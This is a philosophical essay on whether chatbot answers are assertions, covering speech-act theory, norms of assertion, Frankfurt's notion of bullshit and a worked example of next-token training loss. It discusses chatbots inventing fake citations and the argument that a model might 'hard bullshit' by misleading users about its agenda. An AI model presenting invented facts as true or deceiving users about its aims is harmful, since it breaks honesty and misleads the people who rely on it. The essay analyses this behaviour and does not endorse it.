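# Do language models make assertions? The requirement of aiming at truth

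## What is an assertion, and what happens when a chatbot answers a question?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, drawing on patterns in a very large amount of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people routinely ask them factual questions. Philosophers of language disagree about how to describe the answers. When a person tells a friend that Canberra is the capital of Australia, she makes an assertion, which means she claims that something is the case. According to one argument, a chatbot that produces the same sentence does not make an assertion, because asserting requires aiming at truth and a language model aims only at plausible text. On this view, the model's sentences may have their ordinary meaning, but the model is not a partner in a conversation.

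The argument depends on what an assertion is and on how the chatbot produces its sentence. Philosophers had drawn most of the relevant distinctions about assertion long before ChatGPT.

### Content and force

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* begins with examples. A speaker would typically use "There is beer in the fridge" to inform someone, "Is there a beer in the fridge?" to ask a question, "I wish there were a beer in the fridge" to express a wish, and "Put a beer in the fridge!" to give an order. All four sentences concern the same state of affairs, beer being in the fridge. Philosophers call this shared part the content, and what the speaker does with it the force. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce likewise distinguished "between a proposition and what one does with it".

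Gottlob Frege, the German logician from whom the notion of assertoric force comes, saw that grammar doesn't settle whether a sentence is an assertion. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" utters the words "it is raining" in earnest, in the indicative and with their normal meaning. But she hasn't claimed that it is raining, and her conditional could be true on a dry day. Content without assertoric force is therefore common, since every "if" clause contains an example.

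J. L. Austin, the Oxford philosopher who founded the general theory of speech acts, divided what speakers do into three levels. Suppose Bill says to Lisa, "The station is closed." He utters meaningful words in a grammatical construction, which is the locutionary act, the act of saying something. In saying it, he asserts that the station is closed, which is the illocutionary act. If Lisa believes him and takes the bus, he has also persuaded her by saying it, which is the perlocutionary act. Now suppose Lisa had already left the room. Austin thought an illocutionary act needs a hearer who understands it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as plausible for telling but less so for asserting. On that view, Bill failed to tell Lisa anything, but he still asserted that the station was closed.

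*Austin vs. Searle on locutionary and illocutionary acts* (2024) recounts John Searle's objection that Austin's first level, the locutionary act, already carries force, so that saying something would always amount to asserting it, asking it, or the like. A counterexample in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* seems to me to preserve enough of Austin's distinction for discussing chatbots. "She said that she would be more punctual in the future" can correctly report what somebody said without specifying whether she was predicting, promising or practising lines from a play.

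An utterance's effects are also distinct from the act of asserting, and discussions of chatbots most easily go wrong when they confuse the two. A user who reads a chatbot's answer may form a true belief about Australia, but that doesn't show that anyone asserted anything, since people also form true beliefs by reading thermometers.

### Guesses, quotations, performances and lies

Several acts look or sound like assertion but differ from it in force. A quiz contestant who blurts out "Canberra" may be guessing. A guesser also presents something as true, in a weak sense, so asserting must involve more than that. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2017), an assertion is an act of presenting something as true in which the speaker advances a claim.

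Someone who reports that Mitch said "Canberra is the capital of Australia" asserts that Mitch said it, not that it is true. An actor who says on stage "I'm in the biology department" plays a character who asserts that he works there, and the audience has no reason to check whether the actor does. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, add the case of a person who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone. She asserts nothing, even though the sentence is true and she understands it and probably believes it.

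A lie, on the other hand, is an assertion. The liar really does claim that something is the case, and the deception depends on it. Austin compared lying with making a promise one has no intention of keeping: the speaker performs the act, insincerely. This closes off two shortcuts in the debate about chatbots. A sentence doesn't fail to be an assertion because it is false, and it doesn't fail because the speaker disbelieves it. (Whether an asserter must at least be capable of belief is another matter, and a contested one.)

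Philosophers disagree about what makes an act an assertion. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six views: that assertion expresses belief, that it is whatever people do with declarative sentences, that it adds to what the parties to a conversation take for granted, that it commits the speaker, that it is the act governed by a particular rule, and that the word "assertion" does not pick out any single interesting act. A further proposal is that assertion aims at truth, which philosophers have understood in several ways.

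### Where the answer comes from

A user types "What is the capital of Australia?" and a moment later reads "Canberra is the capital of Australia." Roughly the following happens in between.

The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds them to the model, a network of simple computing units joined by connections of varying numerical strength. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software selects a likely one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in, repeating this until the answer is complete.

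Training sets the strengths of the connections. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide it into two stages. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast collection of websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words, and keep adjusting the connections so that its predictions of the next token improve. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but can't reliably follow instructions or take part in a dialogue. In post-training, the developers train it further on good answers to sample requests, which teach it the format of conversation, and on human rankings of rival answers, which push it towards being helpful, honest and harmless. For mathematics and programming, they can also reward answers that pass an automatic check.

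In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) explained how a developer could get dialogue even from a model with no post-training. The developer places the user's question after a hidden preface, which introduces a human user and "a clever and knowledgeable AI agent" and gives a couple of sample questions with the agent's replies. The text then resembles a script, and its most likely continuation is the agent's next line. Chatbots today get most of their conversational manner from post-training, but companies still put written instructions before the user's words to set the character's name, tone and limits.

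Finally, some chatbots use outside sources. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, already mentioned bots that can draw on websites. Typically, the model produces a search request, the surrounding software runs the search and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues from there. So the answer "Canberra" may come from the trained network alone or from a page the software just fetched.

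Shanahan insisted on separating the bare model from the whole system built around it. He thought it was a category mistake to credit the bare model with beliefs, and that crediting the system with beliefs at least made sense, although it was false for the simple question-answering systems he had in mind. What follows considers whether a chatbot makes assertions, where a chatbot is a post-trained model that a company has deployed to answer users in dialogue.

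This account of the machinery isn't enough to show that chatbots don't assert. Shanahan came close to saying it is when he wrote that at the heart of every application is a model that does just one thing, generating likely continuations. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "developers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens" the redescription fallacy. They are right that the inference fails, because it leaves out post-training and treats the goal that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Shanahan could reply, as he said in a footnote, that post-training changes the probabilities only slightly, but we would have to study trained models to find out how much it changes, since a description of the steps can't tell us.

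### Three outputs

It helps to have some fixed cases.

- **Example A.** A user asks for the capital of Australia, and a chatbot answers: "Canberra is the capital of Australia."
- **Example B.** A user asks for a source on some topic, and the chatbot supplies an author, a title, a journal and page numbers, in the same assured tone. No such article exists.
- **Example C.** A user asks for a short story set in a school, and in the story the chatbot writes the line: "Canberra is the capital of Australia."

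A and C contain the same words with the same content, so if they differ, they differ in force. B, unlike A, is false, but nothing in its tone shows this, and if A is an assertion then B seems to be one too. The same token-by-token process produces all of them.

Williams and Bayne draw on the contrast between A and C. Chatbots appear to work in different modes, such as asking questions, issuing warnings, quoting and pretending. When researchers complain that models "hallucinate", they mean outputs like B, falsehoods presented as fact. They don't complain when a chatbot writes something untrue in a story that a user asked for. If the schoolteacher in C had said "Sydney", the user might have taken it for characterisation. The researchers' complaint therefore presupposes that some outputs present things as facts and others don't.

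This is a fair point about how people talk, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots, because the difference may come from the readers. Shanahan thought it did. In his view, a model does the same thing when it completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong" and a sentence about Frodo's homecoming with "the Shire", and only humans know that one answer concerns the real world and the other a novel. Williams and Bayne offer the contrast as a reason to take chatbot assertion seriously, not as proof.

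### Meaning, assertion and partnership

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton asks whether a model that generates "The capital of France is Paris" has *said* something. The question could be whether the output has meaning, whether it is an assertion, or whether the system is a conversational partner, a party to the exchange in its own right rather than a tool or channel through which other people speak. These are separate questions, and arguments about chatbots often shift from one to another.

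In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green disputes an inference made by Emily Bender and her colleagues. Their "stochastic parrots" paper argues that a model's text has no meaning because no communicative intent lies behind it. Green's counterexample is "Mbwa anabweka", a Swahili sentence about a barking dog. Someone who doesn't know what it means can still utter it as a grammatical sentence, treating the first word as a noun and the second as a verb. Austin called this a phatic act, which is more basic than even the locutionary act as Green describes it. The words keep their Swahili meaning even though the speaker doesn't know it, and a bystander can judge the sentence true or false. Dust that happened to settle in the same shapes would be different, because grammar would have played no part in producing the pattern. Since there is good evidence that language models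 are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that their outputs contain real words with their usual meanings. He stays neutral on whether the models perform illocutionary acts such as asserting.

Others reach the same conclusion about meaning in different ways. Millière and Buckner describe several accounts on which a model's words inherit their reference from the human texts it learned from, much as a speaker today can refer to Aristotle through a chain of earlier speakers. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that both base models and chatbots have more than one kind of semantics.

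A serious dissent comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), whose *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* starts from ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, and they naturally take her to be talking about cricket equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would call what she said false, which suggests that her intention fixed its meaning even against the obvious interpretation. On their view, a language model has no such intentions, so nothing fixes what its sentence says. They extend the point to all words, arguing that any string of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages and that only speakers' attitudes determine which conventions apply.

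On ambiguity, Green replies that context usually settles which meaning is right, and that where it doesn't, there may be no fact about which is right, as happens with human speakers too. I don't think the two sides are quite talking about the same thing. Sita's case concerns what a speaker said on one occasion, while Green is defending the meaning that words have in a public language. Example A leaves little room for ambiguity, so there the dissent has to rest on its general argument about conventions, which is harder to accept than the story about the bat. If that argument succeeds, example A isn't an assertion, because it has no content to assert, and the argument about truth becomes unnecessary. The argument about truth assumes that the outputs have meaning, so it is only of interest if something like Green's view is correct.

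Accepting that a sentence is meaningful doesn't commit anyone to calling it an assertion. The "if" clause about rain, the actor's line, the microphone test and the chatbot's output in example C all have content that no one asserts. A philosopher who denies that A is an assertion thinks it resembles C more than it seems to, but she can still agree that it is meaningful English and true. This position is common. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes a literature on why models that produce valid language can't perform speech acts. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) concede more to chatbots than most. As Williams and Bayne report their view, some post-trained models produce outputs whose function is to describe the facts, but those outputs still aren't assertions because nothing bad happens to the model when it loses credibility.

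Being a conversational partner takes more than making assertions. Williams and Bayne point out that if chatbots can't assert, there is little hope of their being conversationalists, since assertion is arguably the central thing people do in conversation. But a machine that could only make claims about the weather would assert without being much of a partner. Monti, in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, grants that a chatbot plays the part of an interlocutor but denies that it is a partner in the full sense. Monti works from Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, in which a participant must be able to reflect on norms and change its own conduct in light of them. A chatbot adapts its behaviour to what the user types, but Monti doesn't think that is enough.

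## What does it mean to say that assertion aims at truth?

Philosophers have meant different things by the claim that assertion aims at truth. An archer aims at a target, a criminal trial aims at a just verdict, and a heart, in a stretched sense, aims at moving blood, but only the archer has to want anything. Similarly, the aim of assertion could be the speaker's own goal, the point of the practice of asserting, a rule that applies to speakers, or a function. The argument that chatbots don't make assertions because they don't aim at truth turns out very differently on each reading.

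### The speaker's goal and the point of the practice

On the most obvious reading, a speaker who asserts something is trying to say something true. When a woman tells her friend that Canberra is the capital of Australia, that is her goal, even if she cares about the truth only because he needs the answer for a crossword. Paul Grice, in "Logic and Conversation" (1975), treated this as something people expect of anyone who cooperates in a conversation: "Try to make your contribution one that is true." Grice was describing cooperative talk rather than defining assertion. The speaker's-goal reading makes the stronger claim that someone who isn't trying to say something true isn't asserting at all.

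In "Truth" (1959), Michael Dummett, the British philosopher who made the comparison with games familiar, considered a description of a game that only sorts the final positions into wins and losses. Someone could memorise such a description for chess, classify every finished game correctly, and still not know that players try to win. Dummett thought that sorting sentences into true and false similarly leaves out part of the concept of truth, which is that people aim to make true statements. He located this aim in what people generally use statements for. A chess player who has been bribed to lose is still playing chess, and the point of the game is still to win.

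Bernard Williams used the same phrase differently in 1966. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that aiming at truth distinguishes fact-stating talk, such as "The moon is about 384,000 km from the Earth", from evaluative talk, such as "Bardot is good". The distinction matters to whether "It is wrong to steal" can be an assertion. It doesn't help us decide whether chatbots make assertions, because a sentence about Australia's capital is plainly fact-stating, and so is a mere conjecture about the moon.

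### A rule about truth or knowledge

Timothy Williamson, in "Knowing and Asserting" (1996), proposed that a single rule governs assertion. It has the form "One must: assert *p* only if *p* has *C*", and philosophers disagree about what *C* is. If *C* is truth, this is the truth rule. Williamson favored the knowledge rule, under which the speaker must know *p*. Others require only that the speaker believe what she asserts, or that she have good reason to believe it. Since nobody can know something false, anyone who follows the knowledge rule also follows the truth rule.

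Williamson drew his evidence from ordinary conversation. People challenge claims by asking "How do you know?" The sentence "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" sounds wrong, even though it could easily be true. Someone who knows only that a lottery ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning shouldn't flatly tell its owner that it lost. The lottery example supports the knowledge rule over the truth rule, because the claim is almost certainly true and yet making it still seems improper.

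Williamson called his rule constitutive, by analogy with the rules of a game. According to Reinikainen's *Constitutive Rules and Internal Criticism of Assertion*, an act must be subject to the rule to count as an assertion, but it can break the rule and still be one. A liar who knows that Australia's capital is Canberra but says it is Sydney has broken the rule and still made an assertion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes Williamson's comparison with giving a command without the authority to do so. A corporal who orders a colonel out of the room has still given an order, even though he had no right to give it.

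The analogy with chess is loose at this point. Somebody who slides a bishop sideways arguably hasn't made a chess move at all, whereas the liar has certainly made an assertion. Marsili, a philosopher who has written several papers on assertion, argues that no coherent meaning of "constitutive" fits Williamson's project and that philosophers should drop the label. They could do that and keep the rule. For the debate about chatbots, the important point is that breaking the rule doesn't stop anyone from asserting, so a critic would have to show that a chatbot isn't subject to the rule in the first place. (What puts a rule in force for a speaker is a separate problem.)

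### Missing an aim without breaking a rule

In *Truth and assertion* (2018), Marsili distinguishes an act's aim, which determines when it succeeds, from a rule, which determines when it is permissible. The aim of a penalty kick is to score. Supporters may criticise a player who misses, but the player has broken no rule. Aims and rules are easy to confuse in the case of assertion because people criticise a speaker who says something false whether truth is the aim of assertion or a rule for it.

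Marsili applies this to a woman called Francesca, who has inherited a collection of rocks and keeps it in a very secure safe. A friend asks whether she owns any meteorites, and she says she has a tiny one at home. She doesn't know that thieves emptied the safe earlier that day.

What Francesca said is false, and it is natural to say both that something is wrong with her assertion and that she did nothing she shouldn't have done. A rule that requires assertions to be true explains the first reaction but conflicts with the second, because she broke that rule. A rule that requires only reasonable belief fits the second reaction but can't explain why falsity in itself counts against an assertion. Marsili's solution is to make truth the aim of assertion and have the rule require something weaker, so that Francesca missed the aim without breaking the rule.

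Defenders of the truth rule reply that Francesca broke it blamelessly. Marsili answers that people think she acted permissibly, which is more than having an excuse. I doubt that anyone's intuitions are that precise, since "she did nothing wrong" could mean either.

Marsili also offers a test for telling aims from rules. A competent and careful person can typically try to achieve an aim and fail, as when a striker hits a penalty well but the goalkeeper saves it. It is hard for such a person to try to follow a rule and fail, for example when trying to move a bishop diagonally in chess. People often try to say what is true and fail, so by this test truth is the aim of assertion rather than a rule for it.

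Basketball's eight-second rule is awkward for this test. A team that gains the ball in its own half has eight seconds to move it forward, and players who are trying to comply sometimes run out of time. Marsili says they aren't careful in the relevant sense, because they put keeping the ball ahead of obeying the rule. They could always have thrown a riskier pass or given the ball away. But Francesca could also have avoided the risk, by saying "I had one this morning" or changing the subject. If the players' alternatives show that the eight-second limit is a rule, hers seem to show that truth is a rule too. Marsili could reasonably respond that a speaker that cautious would hardly ever assert anything, since almost any fact might have changed while she wasn't looking. But then the test depends on how much caution to expect of a speaker, and the two sides could well disagree about that.

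John Turri objected in 2020 that the two reactions to Francesca are consistent, so there is no puzzle to solve. Marsili agreed that they are consistent, as the truth-aim view requires, but replied that a theory still has to explain both. He concluded only that the truth-aim view explains a range of evidence and is a serious rival to the knowledge rule. Marsili (2022) acknowledges in *Affermazioni e verità fra regole e scopi* that the aim by itself determines when an assertion succeeds but not when it is permissible, and he tries to derive the conditions for permissibility from general principles of cooperation.

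Neither side denies that Francesca made an assertion. The invented reference in example B also misses the aim of truth and would break a truth rule, but neither failure is a reason to deny that it is an assertion.

### A function

We can describe aims in terms of functions, without saying that anyone has a goal. The function of a heart is to pump blood, since animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. A diseased heart that can't pump still has that function, which is why we call it defective.

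Peter Graham, in "The Function of Assertion and Social Norms" (2020), explains assertion in a similar way. Hearers benefit from true information, and if they rarely got it, they would stop believing what people told them. Speakers benefit from influencing what hearers believe, and they can keep that influence only if they tell the truth often enough. So the practice survives because many assertions are true. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp set a higher standard in *Sharing Knowledge* (2021), where they hold that the function of assertion is to produce knowledge in hearers. On this approach, a knowledge rule for speakers helps assertion fulfill its function, so the functional reading can explain why there should be a rule.

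If the function belongs to the practice of assertion, then every assertion has it, but we still need to know which acts are assertions. If it has to belong to whatever produces the sentence, then each speaker needs something in its own make-up that acquired the function in the right way, by evolution, learning or design. Whether training could give a language model such a function is partly an empirical question. In either case, a sentence can fail to do what assertion is for and still be an assertion, just as a diseased heart is still a heart.

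### Liars and bullshitters

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", soldiers in the Spanish Civil War ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta says that he is in the cemetery, believing this to be false and wanting to send the soldiers on a pointless search. But the comrade has moved to the cemetery, and the soldiers find him there. Ibbieta is trying to say something false, yet he still makes a claim about where the man is. If asserting something required trying to say what is true, neither his lie nor any other would be an assertion.

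A defender of the speaker's-goal reading might point out that liars do pay attention to truth, because they have to form a view about what is true in order to deceive others about it. Harry Frankfurt made this observation in *On Bullshit*, where he contrasted the liar with the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true or false.

An estate agent tells a buyer, "This is the quietest street in the district." He has never checked and has no opinion about it. He would say the same about a street beside a motorway if he thought it would help the sale. When the lorries start at five in the morning, the buyer can fairly complain that the agent told her the street was quiet. If he replied that he wasn't trying to say anything true, he would be admitting a fault, and his reply wouldn't show that he had made no claim. A liar pays attention to the truth, but this agent doesn't, so weakening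 the requirement from aiming at truth to paying attention to it would still exclude his claim.

Frankfurt also discussed the "bull session", in which friends try out opinions to see how it feels to voice them, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to what they say. Much of what they say plausibly isn't asserted. But a friend in a bull session may care about truth much more than the estate agent does. The friend is excused by the shared understanding, which the agent and the buyer don't have.

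It is much more plausible that the speaker's-goal reading is too strong than that bullshitters don't really assert. If they didn't, hearers would have to find out what a speaker privately cares about before they could tell whether he had claimed anything, and anyone caught saying something false could escape the charge of having made a false claim by proving that he had never cared whether it was true.

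### Can the speaker's-goal reading be repaired?

A simple repair is to say that an asserter presents what she says as true. This covers Ibbieta and the estate agent, but it also covers a guesser, who presents something as true without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the sentence "The proposition that snow is white is true" presents something as true even when nobody is asserting it. A stronger sense of "present" would exclude these cases, but it seems to mean presenting in the way that assertions do, which is what the definition was supposed to explain.

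Marsili, in *The definition of assertion*, keeps the condition that the speaker presents a claim as true and adds a second. The speaker must also take on a commitment, which means that others may criticise her if the claim is false and may expect her to defend it. Suppose someone says, "I guess that Luca kissed Mara." If a friend asks, "Do you really know that?", she can reply that she was only guessing. Someone who says flatly that Luca kissed Mara can't. The commitment therefore separates assertions from guesses. Marsili also needs the first condition because, he argues, people can commit themselves to a claim without asserting it.

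Another repair is to require only that the speaker purport to aim at truth. Dummett later proposed a definition of this kind, on which a speaker makes an assertion if he deliberately conveys the impression of speaking "with the overriding intention of saying something true". That covers most liars, who want to give this impression. But the definition is too demanding for simpler speakers. A child who looks out of the window and shouts "It's snowing!" is expressing what she believes, but she probably isn't trying to convey any impression of her intentions. The definition also doesn't easily cover a minister who keeps repeating a denial that everyone in the room knows to be false, because the minister is stonewalling and has no hope of convincing anyone of anything.

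Marsili's version avoids these problems by distinguishing the purported aim, which comes from the conventions of a practice, from a speaker's personal aim. A chess player who wants to bore his opponent might play for a stalemate. If he gets one, he achieves his personal aim but not the purported aim of chess. Ibbieta failed in his personal aim, which was to deceive, but his assertion achieved its purported aim because it was true.

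The idea that assertion aims at truth draws on the notion of direction of fit, which Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated with two lists. A shopper takes a list to the shop, and a detective who follows him writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match his basket, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match it, the mistake is in the list. Assertions, like the detective's list, are supposed to fit the world. So are conjectures and hypotheses, and Marsili accepts that purporting to aim at truth is necessary but not sufficient for asserting.

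This repair deals well with liars, bullshitters, the child and the minister because it drops any requirement on the speaker's personal goals. But that makes it a version of the practice reading, not really a way to save the speaker's-goal reading.

A critic of chatbots could take an intermediate position and require that an asserter be *capable* of aiming at truth, whether or not she does so on this occasion. Liars and bullshitters have that capacity, but a parrot that has learned to squawk "Canberra is the capital of Australia" presumably doesn't. Games offer some support for this requirement. A grandmaster who throws a match is still playing chess, while a toddler who happens to push the pieces into legal positions isn't, and one plausible explanation is that the toddler couldn't try to win. The capacity also helps explain why the buyer blames the estate agent, who could have found out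 about the street and didn't bother.

The capacity requirement can't define assertion, since actors reciting lines and people testing microphones are able to aim at truth but aren't asserting anything. It could still be a necessary condition, but it leaves open what the capacity involves. If being able to aim at truth requires having beliefs, the critic needs a theory of belief. If it only requires being able to adjust what one says to the evidence, much simpler systems might have it.

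### What an argument against language models would need

The claim that assertion aims at truth is most plausible as a claim about the practice, and so implies nothing about any particular speaker's goals. Suppose a critic argues that a language model doesn't assert because assertion aims at truth and the model isn't trying to say what is true. The argument works only if "assertion aims at truth" means that every asserter is trying to say what is true. But on that reading, Ibbieta and the estate agent would have asserted nothing. A model's indifference to truth would at most put it in the position of the estate agent, who did make an assertion.

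A critic does better with a condition that liars and bullshitters meet but a model might not. The most promising are the capacity version and the version that requires the sentence's producer to have a function of its own, because both require something of the individual speaker. The practice and rule readings can also support an argument, but the critic would have to show that a model can't take part in the practice or be subject to the rule. Showing that the model has no interest in truth wouldn't be enough.

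| Reading of the truth aim | What an individual speaker must have or do | What a critic of language models would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's goal | Try to say something true on this occasion | The model isn't trying to do so (but this reading wrongly excludes liars and bullshitters) |
| Speaker's goal, weakened to a capacity | Be able to aim at truth, whether or not she does so now | The model lacks the ability |
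| Point of the practice | Take part in a practice whose point is saying what is true, with any personal goal | The model can't take part in the practice |
| Rule | Be subject to a truth or knowledge rule, even while breaking it | The rule doesn't apply to the model |
| Function of the practice | Perform an act that belongs to the practice | The model's outputs don't belong to the practice |
| Function of the producer | Have something in its make-up with the function of producing truths, or knowledge in hearers | Nothing in the model has acquired that function |

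## Why do some philosophers say that language models do not aim at truth?

Emma Borg, a philosopher of language at the University of London, thinks that a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meaning but that the chatbot asserts none of them, because "the norm of LLM outputs is plausibility not truth". In "LLMs, Turing tests and Chinese rooms" (2025), she argues that this norm explains why language models mix plausible falsehoods in with truths and then invent evidence for the falsehoods. Cappelen and Dever (2025) quote the central passage of her argument in *Going Whole Hog* in order to attack it.

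### Borg's argument

Her reasoning has roughly this form:

1. A sentence is an assertion only if it answers to truth.
2. A language model's outputs answer to plausibility, not to truth.
3. So a language model's outputs aren't assertions.
4. The outputs are well-formed sentences of a natural language, and the model is sensitive to grammar and context in producing them, so they are meaningful.
5. So the outputs are meaningful but aren't assertions.

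Borg gave her reasons for step 4 in an interview with Mölder (2025), *We Are Reasons-Responsive Creatures*. She also said there that to treat someone as a good conversational partner, she has to assume that he is mostly aiming to tell her the truth. She can't assume this about a language model, she said, because its "operating aim" is to convince and to say what is predictable and likely. She advised people to use these systems and enjoy them, but to check anything important.

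If "answers to" means that whoever produces the sentence is trying to say something true, step 1 is false, because liars make assertions. If it means that people may judge the sentence by whether it is true, step 2 is doubtful. Users judge "Canberra is the capital of Australia" (example A) this way, and anyone who complains about the invented reference in example B applies the same standard.

Borg's talk of an operating aim suggests a better reading, on which an assertion must come from something whose function is to produce truths. A liar could meet that condition, since it is plausible that the human ability to tell people things has that function even when he misuses it. On this reading, step 2 is the claim that a language model has a different function, which needs support from facts about language models.

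The falsehoods by themselves don't provide much support for step 2. Cappelen and Dever reply that people also produce a great deal of error, bias and bullshit, and that most theorists still think humans aim at truth. They are right that a speaker can have an aim and often fail at it, as a beginner at archery does. Borg could answer that the kind of error matters more than the amount, since an honest speaker who misremembers an article doesn't usually supply page numbers for it. But some patients with memory disorders describe in detail events that never happened, and believe what they are saying. So the pattern of errors doesn't show what produces it, and the case for step 2 has to come mainly from how models work.

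Shanahan wrote in 2022 that the bare model "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking", because it lacks the means to use these concepts in anything like the way people do.

### What next-token prediction rewards

During pretraining, developers score a network on how well it predicts each token of a human text from the tokens before it. They call the score the loss, and a lower loss is better. For a text of N tokens, it is

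loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token *i* | all the tokens before it)

The loss is calculated by taking the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averaging these logarithms, and reversing the sign. It would be 0 if the model gave every one of these tokens a probability of 1, and it rises sharply when the model gives one of them a very low probability. The formula does not take into account whether the text is true.

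For example, suppose that 70% of the texts containing the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney", a common error, and 30% continue with "Canberra". For simplicity, this example treats each city as one token and ignores all other continuations.

| Model | Probability of "Sydney" | Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the shares in the texts | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
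| Is confident of the popular error | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Is confident of the truth | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.11 |

The model that is confident of the truth does worst. Its loss is about 0.05 on the 30% of texts that say "Canberra" and about 3.00 on the other 70%, for a weighted average of 2.11. Training would make this model less confident in the right answer and the second model less confident in the wrong one. If *q* is the probability of "Sydney", the average loss is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.7, so the objective rewards a model for matching what people write, including how often they get it wrong.

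The answer a user sees then depends on how the software picks a token. If it always picks the most probable one, the answer is "Sydney" every time. If it picks in proportion to the probabilities, the answer is "Sydney" about seven times in ten. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* explains that a setting called the temperature controls how far the software may depart from the most likely word.

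This example is good evidence that the best prediction can differ from the truth, but it assumes that most of the texts are wrong. If 95% of them said "Canberra", the model that is confident of the truth would have the lowest possible loss, about 0.20. The real share of texts that name Canberra as Australia's capital is presumably closer to 95%.

The example also leaves out context. Suppose all the errors come from casual posts, all the correct sentences come from reference works, and the earlier part of each text makes clear which kind it is. A model could then bring its loss close to zero by predicting "Sydney" in the posts and "Canberra" in the reference works. Some internal means of distinguishing accurate texts from inaccurate ones would help it do this across thousands of subjects. So information about what is true can be useful to a model trained on prediction, even where the training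 doesn't reward the model for saying what is true.

### The charge of bullshit

"ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, gives the best-known version of the claim that language models are indifferent to truth. They preferred Frankfurt's term "bullshit" to "hallucination" for a chatbot's false statements. A person who hallucinates misperceives something, but a language model doesn't perceive anything. "Hallucination" also suggests that something unusual has happened, when the model produces false statements by the same process as true ones.

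Frankfurt sometimes wrote as though bullshitters must also deceive people about what they are doing, but not all of his examples involve such deception. When Wittgenstein's friend Fania Pascal was ill, she told him that she felt like a dog that had just been run over. She had no idea how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to make him think that she did. Hicks, Humphries and Slater therefore distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing.

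They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, and they think it is designed to produce text that looks as if a human wrote it, so it still doesn't intend to convey truths. They admit that their argument for hard bullshit is more speculative. Developers refined the program by a process like artificial selection, which can give a thing a function. If the function of imitating human speech amounts to an intention, then ChatGPT intends to pass itself off as an ordinary participant in conversation, which would mislead people about its agenda.

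Proponents of the argument for soft bullshit raise an objection to it themselves. A rock doesn't intend to convey truths either, but nobody calls a rock a bullshitter. They reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text, seems to perform speech acts without anyone directing each one, and has a design suited to convincing people.

Fisher (2024) doubts that this is enough. Frankfurt's bullshitter is like a politician who tells a crowd, "It is the people who make this town the wonderful place it is," and neither knows nor cares whether that is true or whether the crowd believes it. His indifference is plausibly a state of mind, which a mindless machine couldn't have. Even if indifference is just the absence of an attitude, the bullshitter still has to be a speaker, and speakers normally need intentions. If stones on a beach happen to spell "hi", nobody has said anything, so nobody has said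 it with indifference. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* makes the similar point that a system without beliefs or goals isn't a speaker bound by norms, and that calling its output bullshit confuses imitating concern for truth with having or lacking it.

Fisher nevertheless thinks that the comparison with bullshitters is broadly right, so she offers a definition that a mindless thing could satisfy. On her definition, a model bullshits when it answers a request for facts without first assessing whether its answer is true. This covers the invented reference in example B but not the story in example C, because a user who asks for fiction isn't requesting facts.

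The definition also allows for a model that does not bullshit. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT about an occasion when John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. It produced a detailed account in which he climbed out soaked and smiling. A month later, its reply to the same prompt was that no such incident was documented. Fisher had the impression that ChatGPT had begun to check whether its possible outputs were true, and she argues that suitable safeguards could stop a model from bullshitting.

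Two replies to one prompt are weak evidence, especially since the software picks words partly at random. Training may also have made the model more cautious about odd stories concerning politicians, which would explain the change without any fact-checking. It's also unclear what counts as assessing. A schoolteacher who answers "Canberra" straight away doesn't stop to check it either. If her answer is honest because her memory reflects what she once learned, a defender of chatbots will ask why the results of training can't play the same role for a model.

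David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan want to define bullshit by features of the output instead of the state of its producer. This avoids the puzzle about whether something that can't care can be indifferent. They agree that language models produce bullshit at least some of the time, but point out that models fine-tuned for correctness appear to track the truth, so it is misleading to call those models wholly indifferent to it. The two approaches differ on true answers such as example A. Hicks, Humphries and Slater count A as bullshit, along with everything else ChatGPT writes, because the same process produces all of it. Under an output-based definition, A may be a good answer while B is bullshit.

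### Does bullshit rule out assertion?

Human bullshitters make assertions. Fisher's politician has made a claim about the town, just as the estate agent made one about the street. So we can't combine the two lines of thought by arguing that language models don't assert because they bullshit.

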